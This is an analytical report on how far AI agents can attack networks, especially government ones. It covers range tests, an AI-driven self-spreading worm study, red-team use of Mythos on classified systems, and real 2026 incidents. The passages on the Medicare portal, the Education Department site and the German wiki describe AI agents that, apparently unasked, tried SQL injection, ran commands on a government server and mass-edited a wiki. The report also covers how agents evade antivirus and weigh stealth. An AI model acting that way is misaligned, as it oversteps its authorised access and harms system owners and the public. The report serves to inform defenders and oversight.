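Results of this kind go out of date within months. AISI keeps a set of shorter hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of the tasks the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI cannot say how much further their abilities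 extend.

### Repeated attempts

The same agent's results can vary from failure to success between runs on the same network. In one run of AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 tried to exploit a server with a standard hacking tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the server. An attacker who can make several attempts therefore does better than the average score suggests, as the "any of three runs" columns above show.

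Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm driven by an AI agent. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws they target stops them. This one used an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine, and each new copy then attacked further machines. The model was an open-weight one from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

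The researchers had the agent attack an isolated network of 33 virtual machines from one attacking machine, in 15 runs of seven days each. The setup favored the agent because all the machines could reach one another, each had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran antivirus software, endpoint monitoring or an active firewall.

The agent correctly identified the target's flaw in 82% of its attempts and gained administrator rights in 44%. It then managed to copy itself to 88% of the machines it had exploited. In an average run it gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70%, and copied itself to 20.4, or 62%. (Guan and colleagues give the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but that matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws the agent had identified.)

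Exploitation was the weakest stage. In two-thirds of the failed exploitation attempts, the agent chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code for it. This is a limitation of small models more than of the method, and the exploit benchmarks suggest how much a stronger model would help.

The agent was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network. If each machine fell only once per run, the agent made about 50 attempts in a week to get 23.1 successes at a 44% success rate, or fewer than two attempts per machine. At that rate, a second independent attempt raises the chance of taking a machine from 44% to about 69%. A faster agent would get more second and third attempts, although it would probably still fail to take some machines. The spread slowed towards the end of each run as the harder targets remained.

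The results by type of attack are weak evidence that AI agents do better after gaining a foothold in a network than at gaining one. The agent succeeded in 72% of cases at local privilege escalation, which an intruder needs after getting onto a machine. For web flaws, a common way in from the internet, the rate was between 34% and 49%. But the rates for password attacks and Windows privilege escalation, which are central to moving through a typical office network, were also in that lower range, so any advantage after a foothold depends heavily on what the network consists of. A proper comparison would have the same agent attack the same network from outside and from a foothold inside.

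Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. When given the published advisories, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An internal system that goes unpatched for a few weeks could therefore be vulnerable to an agent already on the network, even if the agent's model was trained before the flaw became public.

### Antivirus, decoys and defenders

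Some of the AgentCyberRange networks had limited defenses. Several ran antivirus or similar software, and in some a second AI agent defended the network by responding to signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, the attacking agents changed the file and quickly regained access. But they repeatedly connected to honeypots, which are fake services that exist only to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs.

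Liu and colleagues don't give success rates with and without these defences, so we can't tell from their study how much a defender reduces an agent's chances. The closest available figure is Astra's success rate of about half in Irregular's separate evasion exercises. In Zero Energy, automated controls failed to stop either Astra model, but no human team was there to follow up.

A rough calculation shows why a response by defenders could matter. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that led someone to shut the attacker out, even an agent that never failed a step would finish only 19% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 32 times). With a 1% chance per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Long attacks through internal networks give defenders more chances to detect the attacker than a single exploit against a public website does, which is one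 reason to expect internal systems to keep some of their advantage.

An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it in time. The civilian agency that intruders broke into in 2024 took weeks to notice them, despite an early alert, while Astra's quickest run through Zero Energy would have finished before the end of the first working day. Defenders at another agency missed CISA's entire 2023 attack. For agencies like these, a range without defenders may be more realistic than it sounds.

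It is also uncertain how easy the agents would be to detect in a real attack. An agent in The Last Ones faces no penalty for being conspicuous, so its behaviour there is weak evidence that it couldn't be stealthy. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their agent no means of hiding, and it left obvious traces, such as the same stolen credentials appearing on many machines. They warn that an attacker could also have the model work on concealment. But stealth takes time and rules out some of the quickest methods, so an agent that tried to avoid detection would probably be slower.

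AISI said in the spring that it would add active defences to its ranges. Until AI agents are tested against such defences, there will be little evidence about whether they can beat a competent security team.

### A trial on a live university network

An obvious objection to ranges is that they are built for an AI agent to attack. They are small, their flaws are often old and plentiful, and the builders may have planted a route for the attacker to find. A real network has thousands of machines, most of them useless to an attacker, and nobody has checked in advance that an attack is possible.

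In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten paid professionals look for flaws in the live computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, or sections. Seven subnets were open to the internet, and five were reachable only through a VPN, a remote-access connection for members of the university. Each participant had an account with a student's access rights.

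The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, uses one AI model to direct several others, then checks their findings in a separate step. The better of its two versions submitted 11 findings in ten hours, 9 of them valid (82%). That version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

That ranking depends partly on the scoring, which rewarded severe flaws and technically difficult exploits. Two professionals had 13 valid findings each, and one of them ranked below ARTEMIS. The other version of ARTEMIS, which ran only on GPT-5, beat five of the ten professionals. Only 55% of its findings were valid, whereas eight of the professionals submitted no false findings.

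Some of the false alarms came from simple misreadings. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS missed it and reported minor faults in the same page instead. Working from the command line helped it once, when it exploited an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

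What the agent did after a success is more relevant to internal systems. The best professionals tended to use a flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. When the researchers later gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it could carry out the attacks but hadn't recognised the opportunities.

ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so its score is now a low estimate of what an agent can do on such a network. Lin and colleagues put the cost of a professional tester at $60 an hour and the cheaper version of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 to solve Zero Energy, which would pay for less than three hours of the professional's time.

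The trial shows that agents can find and exploit real flaws in a large, untidy network that nobody had prepared for them. AISI also found real configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own cloud platform during a two-week search with several models. But Lin and colleagues counted flaws and did not ask ARTEMIS to reach a particular database or take over the whole network. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

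The live trial addresses the objection that ranges are too small and tidy, and Zero Energy addresses the objection that attack routes are planted. Neither addresses the lack of defenders, which remains a good reason not to treat 12 out of 12 as a forecast for a well-run agency. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, so the centre evidently doesn't see this gap as a reason to wait.

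### How the test networks differ from a federal network

| Test | Where the agent starts | Size | Defences | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside the network | Small company | None | 10 per model |
| Zero Energy | In effect inside, with no credentials | Smaller than most company networks | Automated controls, no security team | 12 per Astra model, one unfinished |
| AgentCyberRange networks | At an entry address | 156 machines in 8 networks | Antivirus or a simulated defender in some | 3 per agent on each network |
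| Self-spreading agent | On one attacking machine in the network | 33 machines | None | 15 runs of seven days |
| ARTEMIS | With a student account | About 8,000 machines | Normal university controls, but staff let flagged actions through | One run per version |

Several of the differences make the test networks harder to attack than a federal network. Zero Energy has no employees to trick or cloud accounts to steal, so it offers fewer ways in than a real organisation. AgentCyberRange excludes phishing, attacks on Windows domains and the abuse of cloud accounts. The university's machines mostly ran Unix-type systems, and only a few ran Windows. The studies therefore provide little evidence on phishing or taking over Windows domains, which worked so well for CISA's team in 2023. An agent that was good at those might do better in an agency than its range scores suggest.

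Other differences suggest that federal networks would be harder to attack than the test networks. In the self-spreading experiment, every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other machine. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case, and dividing the network into sections would have slowed the agent down. Federal networks are also much larger than the ranges, and the agents in AgentCyberRange lost a lot of time even with only 10 to 17 decoys in each network. But a student account is a modest starting point, since universities expect thousands of lightly vetted people to have one and design their networks accordingly. An agency employee's account might give an attacker more access.

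Classified networks have no connection to the internet, so an agent inside one can't send questions to a commercial model running on a company's computers. It would need to bring its own model and find a machine able to run it. The self-spreading agent was designed to do that, but in the main experiment its copies shared a pool of processors that the researchers supplied. In a separate test on machines with their own graphics processors, it set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts.

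## Trials on the US government's own systems and code

In 2026, red teams used Anthropic's Mythos to test classified US networks, which have no ordinary connection to the internet, and CISA used it to look for flaws in the source code of government software. The classified test led to a claim that the model broke into almost all of the systems within hours, perhaps the most alarming public claim about AI and federal systems. US officials then gave reporters a milder account, but left out the details needed to establish what happened.

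### From a general's remark to "NSA confirms a breach"

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect national security systems, was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 19, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). At the time, the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and had moved in February to cut the company off.

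Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11 that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so "not in weeks but in hours". He had heard about the work from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* describes this as a brief mention. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced AI models before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). President Trump had just signed an order that made such testing voluntary, so Warner had a reason to pick a frightening example and little reason to go into its technical conditions.

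The Economist quoted Warner three days later. About a week after that, the quotation spread on social media, where some users reworded it as "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. The NSA had not confirmed a breach, and the testers had permission to attack the systems. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, who wrote the article, said on X that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

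Joshi was guessing about the conditions, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* presents his guess as fact and adds that the other tools were "defensive" and the conditions "simulated". The article also dates the test to June 11, the day of the hearing and one day before the government restricted Anthropic's newest models, and suggests that the test explains the restrictions. The Next Web instead attributes the restrictions to a separate dispute over a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

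Joshi later posted an update after a US official told him that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was part of a red-team effort to test the security of internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News copied what appears to be the update, in which Joshi adds that Rudd did use the phrase "hours, not weeks".

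The claim about speed seems to come from Rudd, but it's unclear what Warner got wrong. If his only mistake was missing that this was an authorised test of internal networks, the testers may well have broken into almost all of them. If Rudd was talking about how quickly the model found flaws, there may have been few break-ins or none.

### Finding flaws or breaking in

In another account, published on June 23, a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive classified systems within hours. The Next Web notes that the official did not say the model had exploited them in that time. This account may not independently support what Joshi heard, because neither official has been publicly named and they could be the same person.

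Warner's version and the Associated Press version lead to different conclusions. If Mythos broke into almost all the systems, an intruder with a similar model and the same starting point could probably break into most of them within a working day, and the barriers inside the network would offer very little protection. If Mythos only found flaws, the test shows that classified systems, like nearly all software, have vulnerabilities and that an AI model can find them quickly. It would not show whether an attacker could exploit them. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited only about 5% of the known flaws it was given when standard defences were on.

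But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, so the number of flaws in each system matters. Suppose that each flaw has a 5% chance of being exploitable and that the chances are independent. A system with three flaws would have a 14% chance of containing at least one exploitable flaw, and a system with 20 would have a 64% chance. Neither Warner nor the official said how many flaws Mythos found, but if it found many in each system, it might have been able to break into most of them.

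The two versions could also both be true. Mythos might have found the flaws within hours, and the human testers might have used them to break in over the following days. A general summarising the exercise for a senator could easily describe the two steps as one.

The phrase "not in weeks" suggests a comparison with human testers. If red teams usually get into most of these systems anyway, Mythos only made the break-ins faster. This is plausible, given that CISA's red team took over a civilian agency's whole Windows network in 2023, before models like this existed. The extra speed would still matter, because the defenders who took three weeks to notice the GeoServer intruders might have caught an attack that needed a month but would not have caught one that finished on the first afternoon. The government would have to compare Mythos with a human team on the same systems to learn whether it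 is only faster or can also break into systems that people can't.

### What the June accounts leave out

It isn't clear whose systems the testers attacked. Tom's Hardware and Straight Arrow take "our classified systems" to mean the NSA's own, while the Associated Press refers more broadly to US government systems. Warner presumably meant "almost all" of some selection, since nobody could attack every classified system in the government within hours. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems the testers chose and how they chose them, because breaking into nine out of ten old servers would be much less worrying than breaking into nine out of ten systems picked at random.

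The June accounts also don't make clear whether the systems were live or copies. A copy would allow retries without penalty, as the exploit benchmarks do. On a live network, monitoring or staff might detect the attack, and the testers might have to avoid exploits that could interrupt intelligence work. But a live network also has years of forgotten files and careless passwords that could help an attacker and that a clean copy might lack. Results from live systems would be better evidence about real attacks, but the scores wouldn't necessarily be lower.

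The model may also have had substantial human help. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, adapting Mythos for particular operations. The June accounts don't say whether any of them helped with this test. If they did, and if experienced testers chose the targets and corrected the model's mistakes, the result shows what a very well-supported team can do. That is a reasonable guide to what a foreign intelligence service with its own experts could do, but not to what a criminal with only the model could do.

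"Broke into" could mean reading a single file with an ordinary user's rights or taking control of the system that manages every account on the network. Warner's sentence lacks the details other agencies would need to check their own systems for the same weaknesses. CISA's reports on its own red-team tests include such details, describing which accounts and machines the testers took over and how.

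The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Associated Press in June. The closest thing to an official statement that month came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Defense One, the alliance warned that frontier AI could sharply change the cyber threat within months by helping both attackers and defenders move faster. This fits with what Rudd apparently said about speed, but it is a forecast about AI in general, not an account of the test.

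A repeat of the test might have answered some of these questions, but the red teams had apparently lost access to the model by late June. The official who spoke to Joshi said the teams' authority to use it came through Project Glasswing and had ended. According to Defense One, parts of the NSA also lost access to the newer Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under prior arrangements. The Next Web reports that the NSA was authorised to keep using Mythos on classified networks. These reports are compatible if different parts of the agency had different permissions.

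### Where the testers started

Where the testers started matters more than any other missing detail, because the main protection of a classified network is that outsiders can't connect to it. The official's phrase "internal networks" describes what the testers attacked, not where they began. One Hacker News commenter paraphrased the correction as saying that the testers already had access to the classified side, but the text another commenter quoted doesn't include that claim.

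Even so, the test probably began inside the classified network. A tester on the public internet has no ordinary route into such a network, and getting through a cross-domain connection would have been bigger news than what Warner described. Red teams also often start from an assumed foothold to save time.

The estimated risk depends heavily on where the testers started, as some invented numbers show. Suppose Mythos can take 90% of the systems on a network once it is inside. On an office network that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into, the risk to a typical system is 9%. On an isolated network where that chance is 0.1%, the risk is 0.09%. But if the testers had started from the public internet and still taken 90% of the systems, the risk on the isolated network would be 90%, a thousand times higher, and isolation would give almost no protection.

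Even if the test started inside the network, agencies would still have reason to worry. If intruders without AI could take over only 10% of the systems on the isolated network, Mythos would have raised the risk there ninefold, from 0.01% to 0.09%. A foreign intelligence service might also have a much better chance of a foothold than 0.1%, because it can recruit an employee or tamper with a device before delivery. Isolation also does not stop an insider who already has an account. Only the barriers inside the network limit what that person can reach, and the test would have measured those barriers.

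Installing Mythos on classified networks for defenders could also give an insider access to a capable model that would otherwise be hard to bring in, unless the agency restricts who can use it and monitors what they ask it to do.

Another Hacker News commenter argued that these networks had always relied mostly on isolation for security. The commenter said they run a lot of ordinary commercial software, some of it old, and that a competent tester with access wouldn't need AI to break in. The commenter is anonymous, but outages at the NSA give some support to the point about ordinary software. In November 2026, the agency's classified internal network, NSA Net, suffered outages that the director of national intelligence blamed on maintenance affecting PHP, a common programming language. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that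 it was unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability involved.

Anyone can download PHP and use an AI model to look for flaws in it. An attacker could therefore prepare an exploit outside the classified network and carry it in, without needing the model on that network. Outside attackers would still have to get the exploit onto the network, but the few who manage it could have better tools than before.

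The outage also shows why an agency that trusts a system's isolation might put off patching it rather than risk disruption. The NSA staggered its employees' arrivals and at one point closed its headquarters campus to most of them, although Matishak's source said that national security work continued.

### CISA's audit of government code

CISA is responsible for helping protect civilian agencies, but it got Mythos later than the NSA. It still had no access in April, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), while national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials were negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. On June 11, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials had considered having CISA use the model to scan federal agencies' networks.

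CISA seems to have received full access to Mythos Preview at about the same time. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 17 that the agency had received access about a week earlier but still had no clear guidance from the White House. Anthropic had by then disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers because of the government's restrictions, but CISA apparently kept its access to the older model.

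Three unnamed people told Reuters that by July CISA was using Mythos to search government code repositories for flaws that could let in foreign spies or criminals, according to *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc adds that almost nothing about the work was on the record, so it isn't possible to tell from the July reports how many flaws the model found, how many were real or how many the agencies fixed.

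Searching code differs from the network scanning that officials had discussed in June. A scan from outside the network shows which machines accept connections from the internet, and a scan from inside shows which machines an intruder could reach next. A code repository stores a program's text and its history of changes, but it usually doesn't record everywhere the program runs.

Suppose that Mythos finds a flaw in the code that an agency uses to read uploaded forms. If that code runs behind a public benefits website, anyone could send it a malicious form. If only payroll clerks can upload forms to it, an attacker would usually need access to the agency's network first. The flaw and the model's report on it would be identical in both cases. (The agency might even have stopped running the program years ago and kept the code.)

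The code can show whether a program checks a user's login before it processes a form, and settings stored with the code may show which connections the program accepts. But a firewall in front of the server could block those connections, and its settings are probably kept elsewhere. To work out whether a flaw is exposed, the agency has to match the code to a list of running systems and then check how outside data could reach them. It has to do this before it can work out the patching deadline under BOD 26-04. Mythos could help with some of this work by tracing how data moves through the code, for example from a public form to the database behind it.

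Someone has to confirm each flaw, find out which office owns the program and get that office or its contractor to write a fix. Custom software usually has no outside vendor to issue a patch. CISA may not have enough people for this work. It had lost more than a third of its workforce by April, when its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like", according to Axios.

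The audit could still give defenders an advantage, because CISA can read custom code that outside attackers usually can't. How long it lasts depends on whether the code stays private, and the contractor who left CISA passwords in a public repository shows how easily private material can be exposed. An intruder inside an agency may also be able to read its repositories and run a similar search with another model. That intruder would find the audit's list of unfixed flaws even more useful than the code.

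A search of source code would also miss many of the weaknesses attackers use to move around inside a network, such as the stray passwords CISA's red team relied on in 2023.

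## Incidents in which AI agents attacked internet-facing systems

In 2026, AI agents also attacked live systems whose owners had not agreed to a test. Anyone online could apparently reach the systems in the cases below. In June, an OpenAI agent ran instructions on an Australian government server. In September, hackers' agents took over a university server through a zero-day the agents had discovered themselves. Nobody has shown that an agent took non-public data from a US federal website.

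### Federal websites

OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), the agents accessed public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agents had used SEC credentials, accessed non-public information or changed the SEC's data or systems, and no sign of a vulnerability. If that's right, the agents didn't break into anything.

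On the same day, Transluce, a research lab outside OpenAI, said it had found a failed attempt to hack an Education Department website. Some news reports combined the two announcements. For example, the headline *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes all three incidents to OpenAI's agents.

Transluce's evidence came mostly from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request and keeps copies. The agents sent their requests through the archive, so it kept a record of them. The department's own logs may have shown the archive as the visitor. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents made more than 200,000 requests on June 17 to a department site that publishes civil rights statistics about schools, an average of more than two a second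 over the day.

The requests included one basic attempt at SQL injection, which means entering a database command in a field meant for ordinary data so that the database will run it. In the 40 seconds before the attempt, the agents sent a series of odd values for the field that identifies a state. Cable and colleagues couldn't tell why without seeing the agents' reasoning. The injection failed, and the researchers found no case in their datasets of an agent getting information that wasn't already public.

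The agents had probably not been told to hack anything. Their requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests web research. The question asks which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of racial harassment or bullying. Anyone could get the figures from the site for free, so the injection would at best have saved the agents time.

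These were probably OpenAI's agents. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those used settings that fit the benchmark question. However, anyone can put such a tag in a web request. According to ABC News, Transluce said the agents appeared to come from OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

Transluce was more cautious about attributing a similar case in Canada. On May 28 and June 9, agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, and 13 of them contained rudimentary attacks, which apparently failed. Cable and colleagues "do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", though the tactics resembled those of agents they had linked to the company. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) quotes this caveat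 as if it also applied to the Education Department case.

The Education Department said its reviews had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". This statement is consistent with Transluce's account of a failed attempt, but it does not show whether the department had noticed the attempt before Transluce pointed it out.

Transluce also found agents using aggressive methods, though not hacking, on the websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the SEC and agencies in five states. Some of this activity broke the sites' usage policies, and Transluce said some of it was not clearly attributable to OpenAI.

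The failed injection is weak evidence that federal websites are secure. Any site that checks its input properly will reject a probe this simple, and an agent that was only looking for a statistic had little reason to keep trying. The incident is better evidence about how the agents behave, since they tried to break into a government database apparently without being asked.

### The Australian Medicare portal

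A day after the attempt on the Education Department, an OpenAI agent did get into an Australian government system. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a public website for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

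Someone at OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into another agency's Medicare statistics portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. Canberra time on June 19 (June 18 in the United States).

According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of the program's internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or set up lasting access.

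The Australian government gave a similar account, saying the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). So "hacked Medicare" is misleading if it suggests that the agent accessed people's medical claims.

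What happened to other Australian systems is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says a model reached four government systems. "Reached" could mean anything from loading a public page to taking over the server. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) describes the three besides Medicare as "potentially compromised". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models accessing "Australian government websites" in ways they were not authorised to.

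The files were probably of little value, but the ability to run instructions on the server could have been very useful to a spy, who would have started looking for passwords and connections to other machines. The flaw also seems to have stayed open for almost three months. Services Australia's staff confirmed on September 15 that it existed, 88 days after the agent had used it.

The software tests did not show how well a model can attack a live system without a copy of the program. The Medicare agent succeeded, apparently with only the public page to work from. But one success is not enough to estimate how often this would work, and the same agent had just failed at another agency.

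### Hackers' agents and the MONAI Label zero-day

On November 20, Amazon published a case in which an attacker set out to break into other people's servers, whereas nobody is known to have intended the Medicare break-in. The attacker used Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents for penetration testing (authorised hacking that companies pay for to test their defences).

Amazon's security researchers found the attacker's Cairn server on September 10. It was open to the internet with no login, so they could read all the attacker's prompts and the agents' output. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that the prompts were in Simplified Chinese and the clock was set to Chinese time. Amazon concluded with moderate confidence from these clues and the choice of targets that the attacker was linked to China.

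The operator gave the agents the addresses of servers at universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and the single goal to "obtain shell access" (the ability to run commands on a server). The agents planned and carried out the attacks without the operator choosing each step.

Most of what they tried over the next 48 hours failed. They spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one university's database. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, adds that these actions included an attempt to use Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. On another server, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, roughly 375 for each of about 80 usernames, and none worked.

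The third target ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool that researchers use to label medical images for training AI. The agents mapped the application and found that its upload feature let them write files outside the folder meant for uploads. They wrote files on the server about 11 minutes after mapping the application. Reed (2026) notes in *SecBlog Weekly 013* that the agents got administrator rights only in a later session, although one headline had claimed they had full control after 11 minutes.

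IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reports that Amazon has high confidence the flaw was a zero-day because the company found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it in vulnerability databases. Someone could have known about the flaw privately, but the agents could not have copied a published exploit.

The 11 minutes mostly reflect how easy this flaw was. *AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical Imaging Software* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MONAI Label runs with no login by default, and the flaw let someone with no account write files to the server. The same agents made no progress in 16 hours on a different target. But an attacker with a long list of addresses can succeed even if few of the servers are weak. If 5% of servers had a flaw this easy, a list of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one such server, assuming the servers are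 independent.

The MONAI Label server was almost certainly internet-facing, since the agents started with only an address and apparently had no foothold at the university. A research team's tool seldom needs to accept connections from strangers. If the university had put the server behind a remote-access gateway, the flaw would have been just as serious, but the agents would have had to get past the gateway before they could find the flaw. Of the incidents in this section, this is the clearest case in which taking a system off the internet would probably have stopped the attack.

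Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026) describes how, after the attack on the first server, the human operator decided to send the agents through a tunnel into a second university's network. Amazon inferred that the attacker had used the same flaw to compromise a server there.

On November 23, CISA added the MONAI Label flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and gave federal agencies until November 26 to address it. The developers had published an advisory and planned to include a fix in their next release. Without a fixed version to install, an agency running MONAI Label would have had to restrict access to it or turn it off. The listing shows that someone had exploited the flaw, but not that any agency was running the software.

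According to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, Google warned a software vendor in May 2026 about a zero-day exploit that a well-known crime group planned to use on a large scale. Google's researchers concluded from traces in the code that AI had been heavily involved in writing it. The Amazon case goes further because the agents also chose the method of attack and used it on a live server.

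### Exposure to agents that were doing something else

None of the agents needed anyone to point out a vulnerability, but they differed in how much they found their targets on their own. The Cairn operator supplied the addresses, and the benchmark question names the Education Department's website. The Medicare agent is the best example of an agent choosing its own target. It had a general question about medical spending and moved to the portal after another agency's site blocked it.

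This could change which federal websites come under attack. Criminals and spies pick targets that are valuable to them. For an obscure statistics site with no personal records, V in the earlier formula for when an exploit is worthwhile would be close to zero. An agent looking for a statistic goes to the site because the answer is there, whatever the site's value to an attacker, and may try to break in if the site is slow or awkward to use. Agencies publish a lot of niche data that nobody had much reason to attack before. DiMolfetta notes that former officials warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude into government systems.

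Keeping a system off the internet protects it very well against this kind of accident. An AI agent doing research on the open web has almost no chance of reaching a personnel database on a federal agency's internal network unless it first breaks into an exposed system connected to that network. The protection is weaker against spies, who can go after the records deliberately by sending phishing emails or stealing a password.

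The cases provide almost no evidence about what agents could do in the networks behind the exposed systems. The agents that attacked the Education Department's site never got in. The Medicare agent got onto a server but, as far as OpenAI could tell, went no further. It may have stopped because it had enough data for its answer, so we can't conclude that Services Australia's network segmentation stopped it. The agent apparently never tested whether the server could connect to the systems that hold patient records.

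### Late discovery

The organisations that came under attack don't seem to have discovered any of these incidents first.

| Case | Date of the attack | Who discovered it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education Department | June 17 | Transluce, in a public web archive | Transluce told the department on September 25, 100 days later |
| Medicare portal | June 18, US time | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 84 days later |
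| East Asian universities | September 8–10 | Amazon, on the attacker's open server | Amazon published its account on November 20, 71 days after finding the server |

Two of the three discoveries depended on luck. Transluce had a public record to study only because the agents reached the Education Department's site through an archive that keeps copies, rather than directly. Amazon could read the agents' history because the Cairn operator had not set a password.

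OpenAI had its own records but looked for incidents like this only after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12 but took another four weeks to report it. OpenAI emailed the report to an address for tips from the public, where Services Australia's staff saw it almost 36 hours later, according to Information Age. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short".

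Outsiders also uncovered other activity by OpenAI's agents before the company made it public. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) says OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. A few days later, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported on further sites. A company that doesn't disclose its agents' posts on a wiki may also be slow to disclose something much more serious, such as its agents running instructions on a government server.

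The number of known cases is a lower bound. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had acknowledged earlier activity in May and June 2026 but declined to describe or count it. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the handful of public cases could be a small part of the total even if such behaviour is very rare. If, hypothetically, one run in ten million included an attempt to break into a website, a billion runs would include about 100 attempts.

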